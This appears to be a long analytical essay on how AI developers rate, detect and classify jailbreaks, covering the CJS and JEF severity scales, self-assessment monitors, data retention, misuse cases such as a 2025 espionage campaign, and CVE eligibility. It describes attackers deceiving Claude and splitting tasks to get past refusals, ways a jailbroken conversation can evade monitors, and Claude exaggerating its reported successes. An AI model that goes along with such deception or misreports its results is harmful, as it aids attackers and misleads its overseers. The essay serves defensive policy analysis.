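The rater scores capability gain first. If that score is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational (CJS-0). Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the total determines whether the jailbreak is low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Mitchell reports that Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a jailbreak that obtains an SQL injection example found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

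Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores may seem an odd way to build such a scale, but it makes sense if the scores work like logarithms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each point on any axis doubled the danger. A jailbreak with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1 would then be

2³ × 2² × 2¹ × 2¹ = 2⁷ = 128

times as dangerous as one with four zeros. Adding the scores amounts to multiplying the factors behind them.

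This is also why CJS needs the stop at zero. On a logarithmic scale, a score of zero only multiplies the danger by one. Without the stop, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high total because it was public, easy to use and broad.

Ending the rating when the capability gain is 0 can understate how serious a cautious researcher's finding is. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may demonstrate it only on a tutorial exercise, to avoid producing anything dangerous. A rater who looked only at that output would score the capability gain as 0, never reach the breadth axis, and classify the technique as informational, even though it might also get a model to write ransomware. The rating should reflect the most dangerous output that the technique can obtain, which often only the developer can safely determine.

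A total also doesn't show which scores produced it. A jailbreak scoring 4, 1, 1 and 0 has the same total as one scoring 1, 2, 2 and 1. The first gives experts something powerful that few people know how to get, so secrecy matters a great deal, while the second gives a modest advantage to more people. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that combining compliance, harm and cost into one number can obscure what each contributes, and recommends reporting them separately. Anyone who publishes a CJS rating could easily include the four scores.

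After totaling the scores, the rater may use discretion to raise the rating but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a narrow, unreliable jailbreak revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, the developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon, or the jailbreak could combine with other known weaknesses into something materially worse. The rule prevents a developer from arguing the rating down afterward, but the developer can still score the axes low.

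### Log4Shell on different dates

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, software that a huge number of Java programs use to record their activity. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In two versions of the example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could. The capability gain is large because the attacker has a way into servers all over the world that nobody else knows about. In a third version, a present-day model finds the same flaw in the same way, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore 0, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

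*Worked Examples*, a guide to scoring real flaws, reports that Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score, 10.0, in the US National Vulnerability Database. That is compatible with the CJS rating, because CVSS rates the flaw in Log4j and CJS rates what the jailbreak adds. A server running the old version of Log4j is still just as easy to break into, but an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to do it.

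The ratings would diverge most in the days just after disclosure. Scanners and public exploits appeared quickly, so a jailbreak that found Log4Shell a week after disclosure would have added little to what attackers already had. But most companies were still repairing their systems, and attackers were very active. A jailbreak can therefore have a low CJS rating even when the attack it would help with is dangerous.

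### The moving baseline

Measuring against current tools prevents alarm over a model that only repeats what a free scanner can do. Anthropic applies the same principle to its safeguards. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but it does not try to stop it from finding easier ones, because defenders need to find and fix them. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would rate low on this axis if, as Resilient Cyber reports, Amazon saw the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested.

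A moving baseline can miss gradual change. Suppose each new model lets attackers do 10% more than the best tool already available. A jailbreak of any one model would get a low score for capability gain. After ten such models, attackers could do about 2.6 times as much as at the start (1.1¹⁰), but no single rating would reflect the total increase.

A fixed baseline avoids this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. It estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely each attack is to succeed and how much harm follows, and examines how AI changes those figures. Such an estimate would show the cumulative growth, so the fixed baseline is better for a government trying to judge whether the overall danger is growing. But by that standard a jailbreak of almost any capable model would look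 serious, so the moving baseline is better for a developer deciding which of twenty jailbreaks to fix first.

Severity also depends on which tools count as already available to attackers. Anthropic includes other AI models in this baseline, but a rival's model can do much more once someone has jailbroken it, as FAR.AI cheaply did with Grok 4.5. Including a jailbroken Grok means that one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks. But leaving it out exaggerates what attackers gain, because they can simply use Grok. Including it seems more accurate, provided that someone has shown it can do the same task, and the model with weaker safeguards then becomes the more urgent problem.

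A developer that gives its own model a 0 should have to name the tool that can do the same thing and publish the comparison. The comparison also has to be fair. If Fable 5 found a flaw by searching a million lines of code, it proves little that a cheaper model can find the same flaw when someone shows it the right twenty lines.

### Other ways to rate a technique

CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion overlap heavily with CJS. Unlocks, like capability gain in CJS, covers how dangerous the output is and whether attackers could get it elsewhere. Diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, from a single sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published prompt. Universality is wider than the breadth axis in CJS because it includes jailbreaks that work across unrelated subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons.

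Depth, which has no direct equivalent in CJS, concerns whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, for a longer conversation, or while the model acts as an agent on a long task. It is a useful addition because an agent that keeps working on an attack for hours may be far more dangerous than a chatbot that answers one question about it. A shallow jailbreak may also be an early version of a deep one. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and had extended it to agentic work within days.

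CNAS links the assessment to a range of responses, though it gives no formula for combining the axes. The responses range from patching the one jailbreak to cutting off public access, with wider safeguard repairs and user identity checks in between. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

The AI industry's main proposal came in November 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit of leading developers. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as a CVSS-style rating system that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to three of the CJS axes. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed its members in June as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Membership does not commit a company to using the scale, and xAI, which makes Grok, was not on the list.

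0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, has a scale with an explicit formula. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of models it affects. RT, or retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which it works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the output on a scale from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces output of 80% quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

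JEF has two advantages over CJS. It gives a higher score to techniques that also work on other companies' models, which none of the four CJS axes covers, and two people with the same test results will get the same score. To measure fidelity, 0DIN uses standard tests that check, for example, how completely an answer covers the production of a nerve agent, or how much of the opening chapter of *Harry Potter* a model reproduces word for word.

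The formula leaves out how dangerous each subject is and what the attacker could already get elsewhere. Its retargetability term counts a copyrighted novel and a nerve agent equally. Suppose a jailbreak produces flawless instructions for a nerve agent but works on no other subject and on only one of 31 models, from one of five vendors. It scores about 3.5. A jailbreak that works on every model and every subject but produces output of only 40% quality scores 8.2. That ranking suits a company buying techniques that many developers need to fix, but it would be a bad basis for deciding when to notify the government.

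### Rating what happened

In 2024, Microsoft's position was that severity depends on the consequences of a jailbreak, not the technique. Two years later, it was helping to develop CJS, which rates techniques. The two positions are compatible if the ratings serve different purposes. The developer needs the technique's rating to decide what to repair, but a high rating doesn't make every use of the technique a serious event. A thousand people might use a CJS-4 prompt, which exploits a critical weakness, just to make a chatbot swear. One criminal might use a CJS-1 jailbreak to complete an attack that shuts down a hospital, which would need help whatever the technique's rating.

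Raters can grade the consequences of an agent's actions quite precisely, because the system records every action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent by the worst thing it did. At level 0, the agent refuses the attacker's instructions or completes only the user's legitimate request. At level 6, it takes a series of increasingly serious steps, such as sending private material to an outside address and then deleting the record of the transfer. The levels in between depend on whether an action used special privileges, affected something outside the task, or could not be undone.

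In at least one case, the grading showed that a defence that appeared to have stopped every attack had still let an agent leak something it should not have accessed. But this method only works after an agent has acted, and the tests used prompt injections in a simulated workplace. A jailbreak that only one researcher knows about has no real-world consequences to grade, so someone has to estimate what attackers could do with it.

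### Whether raters agree

Experience with CVSS suggests that raters will often disagree, even with a detailed specification. The National Vulnerability Database scored one software flaw 8.8 ("high"), while the security company Snyk scored it 5.5 ("medium"), according to *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026). *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of how language models score reports from bounty schemes, describes a real report whose score changes by up to 1.4 points depending on how a single metric is interpreted.

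CJS requires more judgement than CVSS, and Anthropic published examples with its draft but no test of whether separate raters agree. If two raters gave the same score on each axis 80% of the time, and their disagreements were independent across axes, they would agree on all four axes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). They would agree on the final band more often, since small differences can cancel out or fall within the same band. But each band is several times more serious than the one below it, so a disagreement of even one band is substantial.

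The boundary between 0 and 1 on capability gain needs the most care, because two competent people could easily disagree about whether a tool gives an expert a slight advantage or none. A jailbreak that scores 0 is informational, even if it is public, easy to use and works on many tasks. Scoring the same jailbreak 1 means the points from the other axes count as well, which could raise it several bands.

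A sensible test would give twenty written-up jailbreaks to raters from developers, governments and independent laboratories to score separately. It should measure accuracy as well as agreement, because raters who share a blind spot could be unanimous and still wrong about the most serious cases. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, a panel of AI judges largely agreed with the scale's fixed rules but shared a blind spot for attacks that escalated over several steps.

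### Who should do the rating

A developer knows its own product best. It can see which safeguards failed, run the technique on dangerous requests under controlled conditions, and check whether other users have tried something similar. But it also has the most to lose from a high rating. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that these developers listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

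Outsiders may also have an interest in how serious a jailbreak is rated. A researcher may earn more money or attention from a finding rated critical, and a rival company may benefit from the harm to a competitor. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), make the assessment, although companies outside the United States might not trust the result.

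The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies being evaluated will struggle to gain credibility. It would prefer that an independent body own the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, though the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

Applying the scale is a separate job from owning it, and matters more for any particular jailbreak. The developer could reasonably give the first rating, since it has to decide on a repair within hours. It should then show its four scores and its reasons to the person who reported the jailbreak, who cannot challenge a rating made under a secret rubric. An outside body would need to step in only when their ratings differ by a band or more, or when the developer scores the capability gain as 0 for something that a government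 considers dangerous. Repair deadlines would need a separate commitment, because a "high" rating does not oblige anyone to act by a particular date.

### Whether a cyber scale works for biology

Some of CJS would transfer easily to biological weapons. Discoverability means the same thing in any subject. Breadth matters at least as much, because making a weapon takes many steps and failure at one can ruin the rest. In its 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic described the most concerning techniques as universal jailbreaks that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions within a domain.

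A severity scale for biology should probably give a jailbreak more credit for covering a whole process than for working on many unrelated tasks. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a jailbreak has a 75% chance of producing a usable answer for each. If the chances are independent, it will cover all ten about 6% of the time. At 95% per step, it will do so about 60% of the time. The difference would be smaller in practice, since an attacker can fill some gaps from books or other people.

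Capability gain transfers less well to biological weapons. CJS gives its top score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly accelerate experts, which is reasonable when skilled hackers are numerous and active. But few people have the skills to make a biological weapon, so a jailbreak that brought thousands of novices up to a basic level might be worse than one that saved a specialist some time. Raters also can't safely test instructions for making a pathogen by following them, whereas a security researcher can run an exploit against a test machine in an afternoon.

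The biggest difficulty is that the baseline moves as knowledge spreads, so a jailbreak's capability gain can fall to 0 before there is any defense against the harm. By the time Log4Shell's rating falls to zero, defenders have scanners that find the flaw and a corrected version of Log4j to install, so the spread of knowledge has helped them as well as attackers. If instructions for a dangerous pathogen become widely available, a jailbreak that repeats them would also have a capability gain of 0, but there may be no vaccine.

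## Finding out whether attackers have used it

A severity rating estimates what attackers could do with a jailbreak, but the developer also needs to know whether any of them have already used it. If the online shop with the faulty search box found evidence that a thief had taken its customer list, the vulnerability would become an incident, and the shop would need to warn its customers.

As long as only a researcher knows about a jailbreak, the developer's main task is to repair the safeguard. Once an attacker has used the jailbreak, the developer also has to close accounts, preserve evidence, look for victims and perhaps meet a legal deadline.

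### What the developer has to check

The developer usually starts by searching stored conversations. A search for the exact wording of the reported prompt will find only the people who copied it, so the developer also has to search for reworded versions and similar requests. Many matches will come from the researcher who reported the jailbreak, the developer's own testers and curious users. After excluding these, the developer has to determine which of the remaining attempts got past the safeguards.

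Blocked attempts can still be worth investigating. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a grant application that one of the company's classifiers blocked in May. The application proposed research that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. The platform's developer had also built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, but the blocked request may simply have gone to another model.

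The developer also has to look for linked accounts. One Iranian operation spread its work over free accounts in 16 organisations. Shared network addresses can connect such accounts, but a link does not prove that every account took part. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian group building attack drones, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Sometimes the account holder is a victim. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to the model, so the activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners.

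Harm outside the platform is the hardest to establish. Anthropic can watch someone prepare a propaganda campaign on Claude, but once the material is published elsewhere, it relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms to follow the campaign.

A search may find no misuse because it left out the relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no other case as serious. None of these incidents involved a user's jailbreak, but a search for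 jailbreak use can miss records in the same way. A developer that reports finding no misuse should specify which products, accounts and dates it searched.

### A model that reviews its own conversations

Developers also monitor conversations continuously rather than waiting for reports. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, along with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

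On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was also an AI model, working from written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two AI systems and don't account for misuse that both missed. If the stronger classifier caught 90% of real misuse and self-assessment caught 78% of that, self-assessment would catch about 70% of all real misuse, plus any it flagged among the cases the classifier missed.

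When misuse is rare, most flags are wrong, which is the same problem graders in jailbreak tests have when successes are rare. If 1,000 conversations in a million were harmful, only about one flag in fourteen would be correct. Reviewers could not read everything with equal care, so they would depend on the priority score. That makes the 94% figure more important than the 78%.

A more basic problem is that the attacker may have just manipulated the model doing the review, since the jailbreak is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency and expects companies to keep separate controls alongside self-assessment. Even with an overall detection rate of 78%, the rate for successful jailbreaks could be much lower, so it would help to measure those separately. The method is still a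 useful addition, because Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

Even a model that nobody has manipulated can fail to detect misuse if the evidence is outside the conversation. Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. More than 4,700 Claude personas talked with at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

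### What keeping conversations makes possible

Operations like the dating apps become visible only when someone compares many conversations, which usually requires storing them. Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which it stored nothing. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended this arrangement for its most capable models. Under *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it kept their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic argued that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations hoping one will work.

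Thirty days of data is not much for an investigation. If an attacker starts using a jailbreak on 1 March and a researcher reports it on 20 April, the developer can search back only to about 21 March, and the records of nearly three weeks of use are gone. Anthropic keeps data longer if it is already part of a safety investigation, but that helps only if somebody noticed the misuse before the data was deleted.

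Stored conversations also let a developer check what happened while a safeguard was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case. The setting that stopped the classifiers from blocking requests also stopped them from logging suspicious ones, so investigators had no flags to review. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it scanned them with a newer model, and staff read 62 that the scan marked as high risk. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

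Most of the people who lose privacy have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Hospitals and law firms also put confidential material into these systems, and any stored copy could leak or end up in court. Anthropic's June rule limited access to a small group of approved reviewers, who could open only conversations flagged for potential serious harm or those a customer asked them to read. The reviewers could not export anything, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they looked.

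The company changed its approach within three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the data in cloud accounts that the customer controls. Anthropic also restored zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for eligible customers until the system was ready. In the meantime, it was much less able to detect misuse spread across those customers' requests.

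A public beta followed in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that automated checks look for patterns across requests, and that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. The system sends the customer's security team alerts that contain no prompts or responses. The alerts should work well when a thief has stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief. They will be much less useful when the customer is the attacker, unless Anthropic also acts on them.

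Some customers do use privacy arrangements to conceal content, as the platform for life scientists did when it sent its traffic through a zero-retention service. Anthropic apparently learned as much as it did because the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic uses the case to argue for retaining data, and the evidence supports it on this point.

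### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-documented case of attackers getting past a model's safeguards began in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

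The case was a jailbreak because the operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for, and Claude did things that its training should have led it to refuse. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, also describes the operators as bypassing AI guardrails, though its entry appears to rest on Anthropic's account. It is less certain how much the deception contributed, because each task looked legitimate in isolation and Claude might have done some of them for anyone. Sending the same requests without the false story would show how many depended on it.

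Anthropic discovered the campaign itself when sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings in November.

The investigation confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic could not rely on Claude's own reports of success, which were often exaggerated. Some of the credentials it reported obtaining did not work, and some of the discoveries it described as critical were publicly available information. A developer that counted every success reported in the transcripts would have overstated the harm, and might have told some organisations about break-ins that never happened.

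### Weapons and surveillance cases from 2026

In 2026 Anthropic disrupted a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no session revealed the whole project. They test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

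Anthropic found the group through its own investigation into suspected weapons work. It banned the accounts and shared information with government and industry partners, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. There is no evidence that the group put a weapon into service. A definition of "incident" that required physical harm would therefore exclude this attempt to build a ballistic missile, which seems wrong.

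Attackers do not always need a jailbreak to misuse a model. Anthropic also banned accounts that it linked to Chinese police and state security bodies. In one case, Claude refused to prepare a report on suppressing unrest, but the user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In another, Claude never refused and no safeguard intervened across many sessions, even though the work included profiles of overseas activists and details of where they planned to protest.

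A rule that applied only to jailbreaks would cover the first of these cases and miss the second. The difference hardly matters to the people under surveillance, but it matters to the engineers, who have to make Claude's refusal harder to overcome in the first case and teach Claude to recognise the request in the second. It is not clear from Anthropic's account what happened to the ten citizens or whether anyone warned them. Anthropic says only that, across its cases in general, it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

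### What the public record leaves out

Nearly all the detailed evidence here comes from one company's reports about its own product. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they cannot show how common jailbreak use is. Nor does Anthropic always state whether a jailbreak was involved. For example, it describes how a Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild malware and steal mail, but not whether the group had to overcome any refusals. Outsiders can sometimes check part of such an account against evidence from the victims' side. Microsoft had already published a report in July 2026 on the method this group used to attack hotel guests.

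Developers also have reasons not to publish what they find. Gleave cites legal scholars who warn that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the records could help people who sue it. A developer that publishes many cases may be looking harder for them than one that publishes none.

Evidence about other groups is much weaker. Gleave mentions reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. He does not identify the models or describe what the attackers got from them. These reports are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show that any particular jailbreak led to an attack.

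A model's absence from the record is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos in the nine months it covered, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of those months, and skilled attackers may have escaped detection.

Open-weight models leave a much larger gap because people can run them on their own machines, where developers can't see the conversations. Attackers using these models often would not need a jailbreak. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes tests at the company Scale AI that gave models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks and similar misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and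 the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

An attacker can also use a monitored model to build something that then runs on an unmonitored one. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the platform runs on local models, so the ban did not stop it.

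## Deciding whether it counts as a vulnerability

Software companies have an established routine for flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Someone reports the flaw, the company confirms it, and it gets a public number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so everyone who runs the software can tell which flaw a warning or patch refers to. A jailbreak that counts as a vulnerability can go through this routine. Otherwise, the report may go to a different team, with different rules on payment and publication, or to nobody.

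### The CVE definition

CVE is a voluntary international programme in which organisations called numbering authorities assign identifiers to vulnerabilities. Many of these organisations are software companies that number flaws in their own products, and others are researchers, national response teams and companies that run bounty schemes.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability in two parts. The first is one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality is harmed when people read data they have no right to see, integrity when they alter it, and availability when the system stops working for its users. The online shop's faulty search box meets this test because it lets a stranger copy or change the customer database.

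The second part is a set of conditions or behaviours "that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules leave unclear whether this part only restates the first or stands alone. If it only restates the first, a jailbreak would qualify only if the attacker harmed data or a service. Breaking a security policy would be enough if the second part stands alone, and a developer's list of forbidden requests might be such a policy. This broader reading has some support because the rules' examples of a security impact include any "violation of security policy", along with extra access for the attacker and reduced availability.

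Numbering authorities also may not refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI. They have to look at what went wrong.

### Two jailbreaks of a shop assistant

Suppose the online shop adds an AI chat assistant that can look up orders, and a customer jailbreaks it to write a convincing phishing email. The customer hasn't seen anyone else's data or changed anything on the shop's systems, and the assistant is still running, so there is no vulnerability under the first part of the definition. The case is arguable under the second part because the shop told the assistant not to write such things, but that instruction protects strangers who might receive the email and has little to do with the shop's security.

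Another customer jailbreaks the same assistant into looking up a stranger's order and revealing the stranger's home address. This is clearly a loss of confidentiality, even though the attacker used ordinary English instead of code.

In the second case, the jailbreak is the exploit, and the vulnerability is in how the shop built the assistant. The shop gave the assistant access to every customer's orders and relied on the model to show each customer only their own. If the shop's software let the assistant open only the orders of whoever was logged in, the same jailbreak would not expose anyone else's. The shop can therefore fix the vulnerability without making the model harder to jailbreak.

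GitLab, a platform where teams store and discuss their code, had a similar flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private discussion (CVE-2024-3303). CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, an online copy of a catalogue of the mistakes behind vulnerabilities, classes the mistake as a failure to neutralise input used in a model's prompt. It also lists the affected versions, starting at 16.0, and the three releases that fixed the flaw. CIRCL also includes guidance that jailbreaking may have a different root cause, so the GitLab case is a precedent for data leaks but not for jailbreaks in general.

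The CVE Program's own AI working group seems to draw roughly the same line. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, an article for the security company Zafran, reports the group's early conclusion that prompt attacks which merely evade detection should generally get no identifier, while those that expose personal data can get one. The group surveyed its members about which cases they would give an identifier, and the CVE Program (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed". By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

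### The case against classification

The phishing email is the harder case. One objection to counting it as a vulnerability is that the attacker has crossed no security boundary. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, quote Google's explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". They also make a comparison with spell-checkers, since nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. That comparison works well for a rude poem, but less well for a model that can do much of the labour of a cyberattack and whose developer has told the public that it won't.

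Models also behave partly at random, so it can be hard to establish that a defect exists. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that everyone expects a machine-learning system to make some mistakes. A report that one junk email got past a spam filter is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. This seems the right standard for jailbreaks too, because it excludes a screenshot of a one-off success but includes any technique that works repeatedly.

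Naming the affected version is also difficult. A CVE record must identify at least one product and should identify the versions that contain a fix, as GitLab's does. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards overnight, and Cattell and colleagues note that users cannot see the version and nobody can reproduce the problem once it is fixed. Even the product's name can be ambiguous. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw in Claude they need to know the model, the version, the mode, and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or collect the other details in a free-text box.

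The most serious practical objection is that nobody can say how many vulnerabilities a jailbreakable model has. The weakness behind a jailbreak is spread through everything the model learned about when to refuse, whereas in ordinary software an engineer can point to the faulty code. The CVE Program tells numbering authorities to give separate identifiers to problems that a company could fix independently, but it is often impossible to judge in advance whether two weaknesses in a model can be fixed that way.

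Assigning one CVE identifier per jailbreak technique is the sensible middle course between numbering every successful attempt and giving each model a single identifier. Participants in Gray Swan's red-teaming contest broke a model 157,308 times, more than three times the 48,171 CVEs that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives for all of 2025. Most of those successful attempts were presumably variations on a much smaller number of techniques. A single identifier for "this model can be jailbroken" would apply to almost every model and stay open as long as the model was in use. Even with one identifier per technique, a developer may block the reported wording and leave a close variant working. The rules allow a numbering authority to treat what remains after an incomplete fix as either the old vulnerability or a new one.

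CVE might therefore be a poor register of jailbreaks even if every jailbreak met its definition.

### OpenAI's exclusion

OpenAI is the numbering authority for its own products. Its policy, published in November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. OpenAI does not number what it calls "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which include jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report them through other channels.

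OpenAI's policy also generally limits identifiers to software that it distributes, which excludes problems on its own servers, because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI fixes those. The CVE rules do allow identifiers for services that exist only online, and have a special tag for them. Under OpenAI's policy, though, a flaw in ChatGPT that exposed one user's conversations to another might get no identifier from OpenAI either, although it would plainly be a security vulnerability. The lack of a CVE number for a problem in ChatGPT is therefore no evidence that the problem was minor.

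As the company responsible for ChatGPT, OpenAI gets the first chance under the rules to assign an identifier to a flaw in it, but its decision is not final. If a company has announced in advance that it will not assign one, and the flaw is already public, a supervising organisation called a Root has to make its own decision, and can direct another authority to assign the identifier. An authority that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should lean towards assigning one, so that people have a name for the problem. Someone could use this procedure to press for an identifier for a published ChatGPT jailbreak. A Root that read the definition narrowly would refuse, and the rules would support that decision about as well as the opposite one.

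### NVIDIA's argument about where identifiers belong

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues more generally that a model is a file of numbers, and that the exploitable mistakes are in the frameworks that load it and the applications that use it. NVIDIA says anyone proposing an identifier for a model should ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. It expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case.

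NVIDIA's article compares jailbreaks and similar attacks to a form of SQL injection in which the attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed it the attacker's queries. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is likewise applying its parameters as trained, and that the application failed to detect or limit hostile requests. The article makes an exception for models whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor. Such a model is a particular compromised file that users can identify and avoid, so an identifier may be useful.

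NVIDIA's argument is persuasive for an open-weight model on its own, which anyone can run without safeguards, but much less so for a commercial service. Claude Fable 5, as the public uses it, is an application in NVIDIA's sense, because Anthropic surrounds the model with classifiers, account controls and monitoring. If the application is supposed to catch hostile requests, a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers is a failure of the application. NVIDIA accepts that any identifier for such an attack would belong at the application level. Its argument therefore mostly settles where an identifier should go and leaves open whether a text-only jailbreak should get one.

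The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "as trained." Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, so a model that complies with one has failed to do what its developer intended, even though every calculation was correct. NVIDIA's second question is better, because an identifier would add nothing for most generic attacks. NVIDIA also makes some of the software it wants the identifiers to cover, so the article is not simply an attempt to avoid blame. Keller notes that bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs models for applications, have received CVE numbers in the normal way.

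### The case for classification

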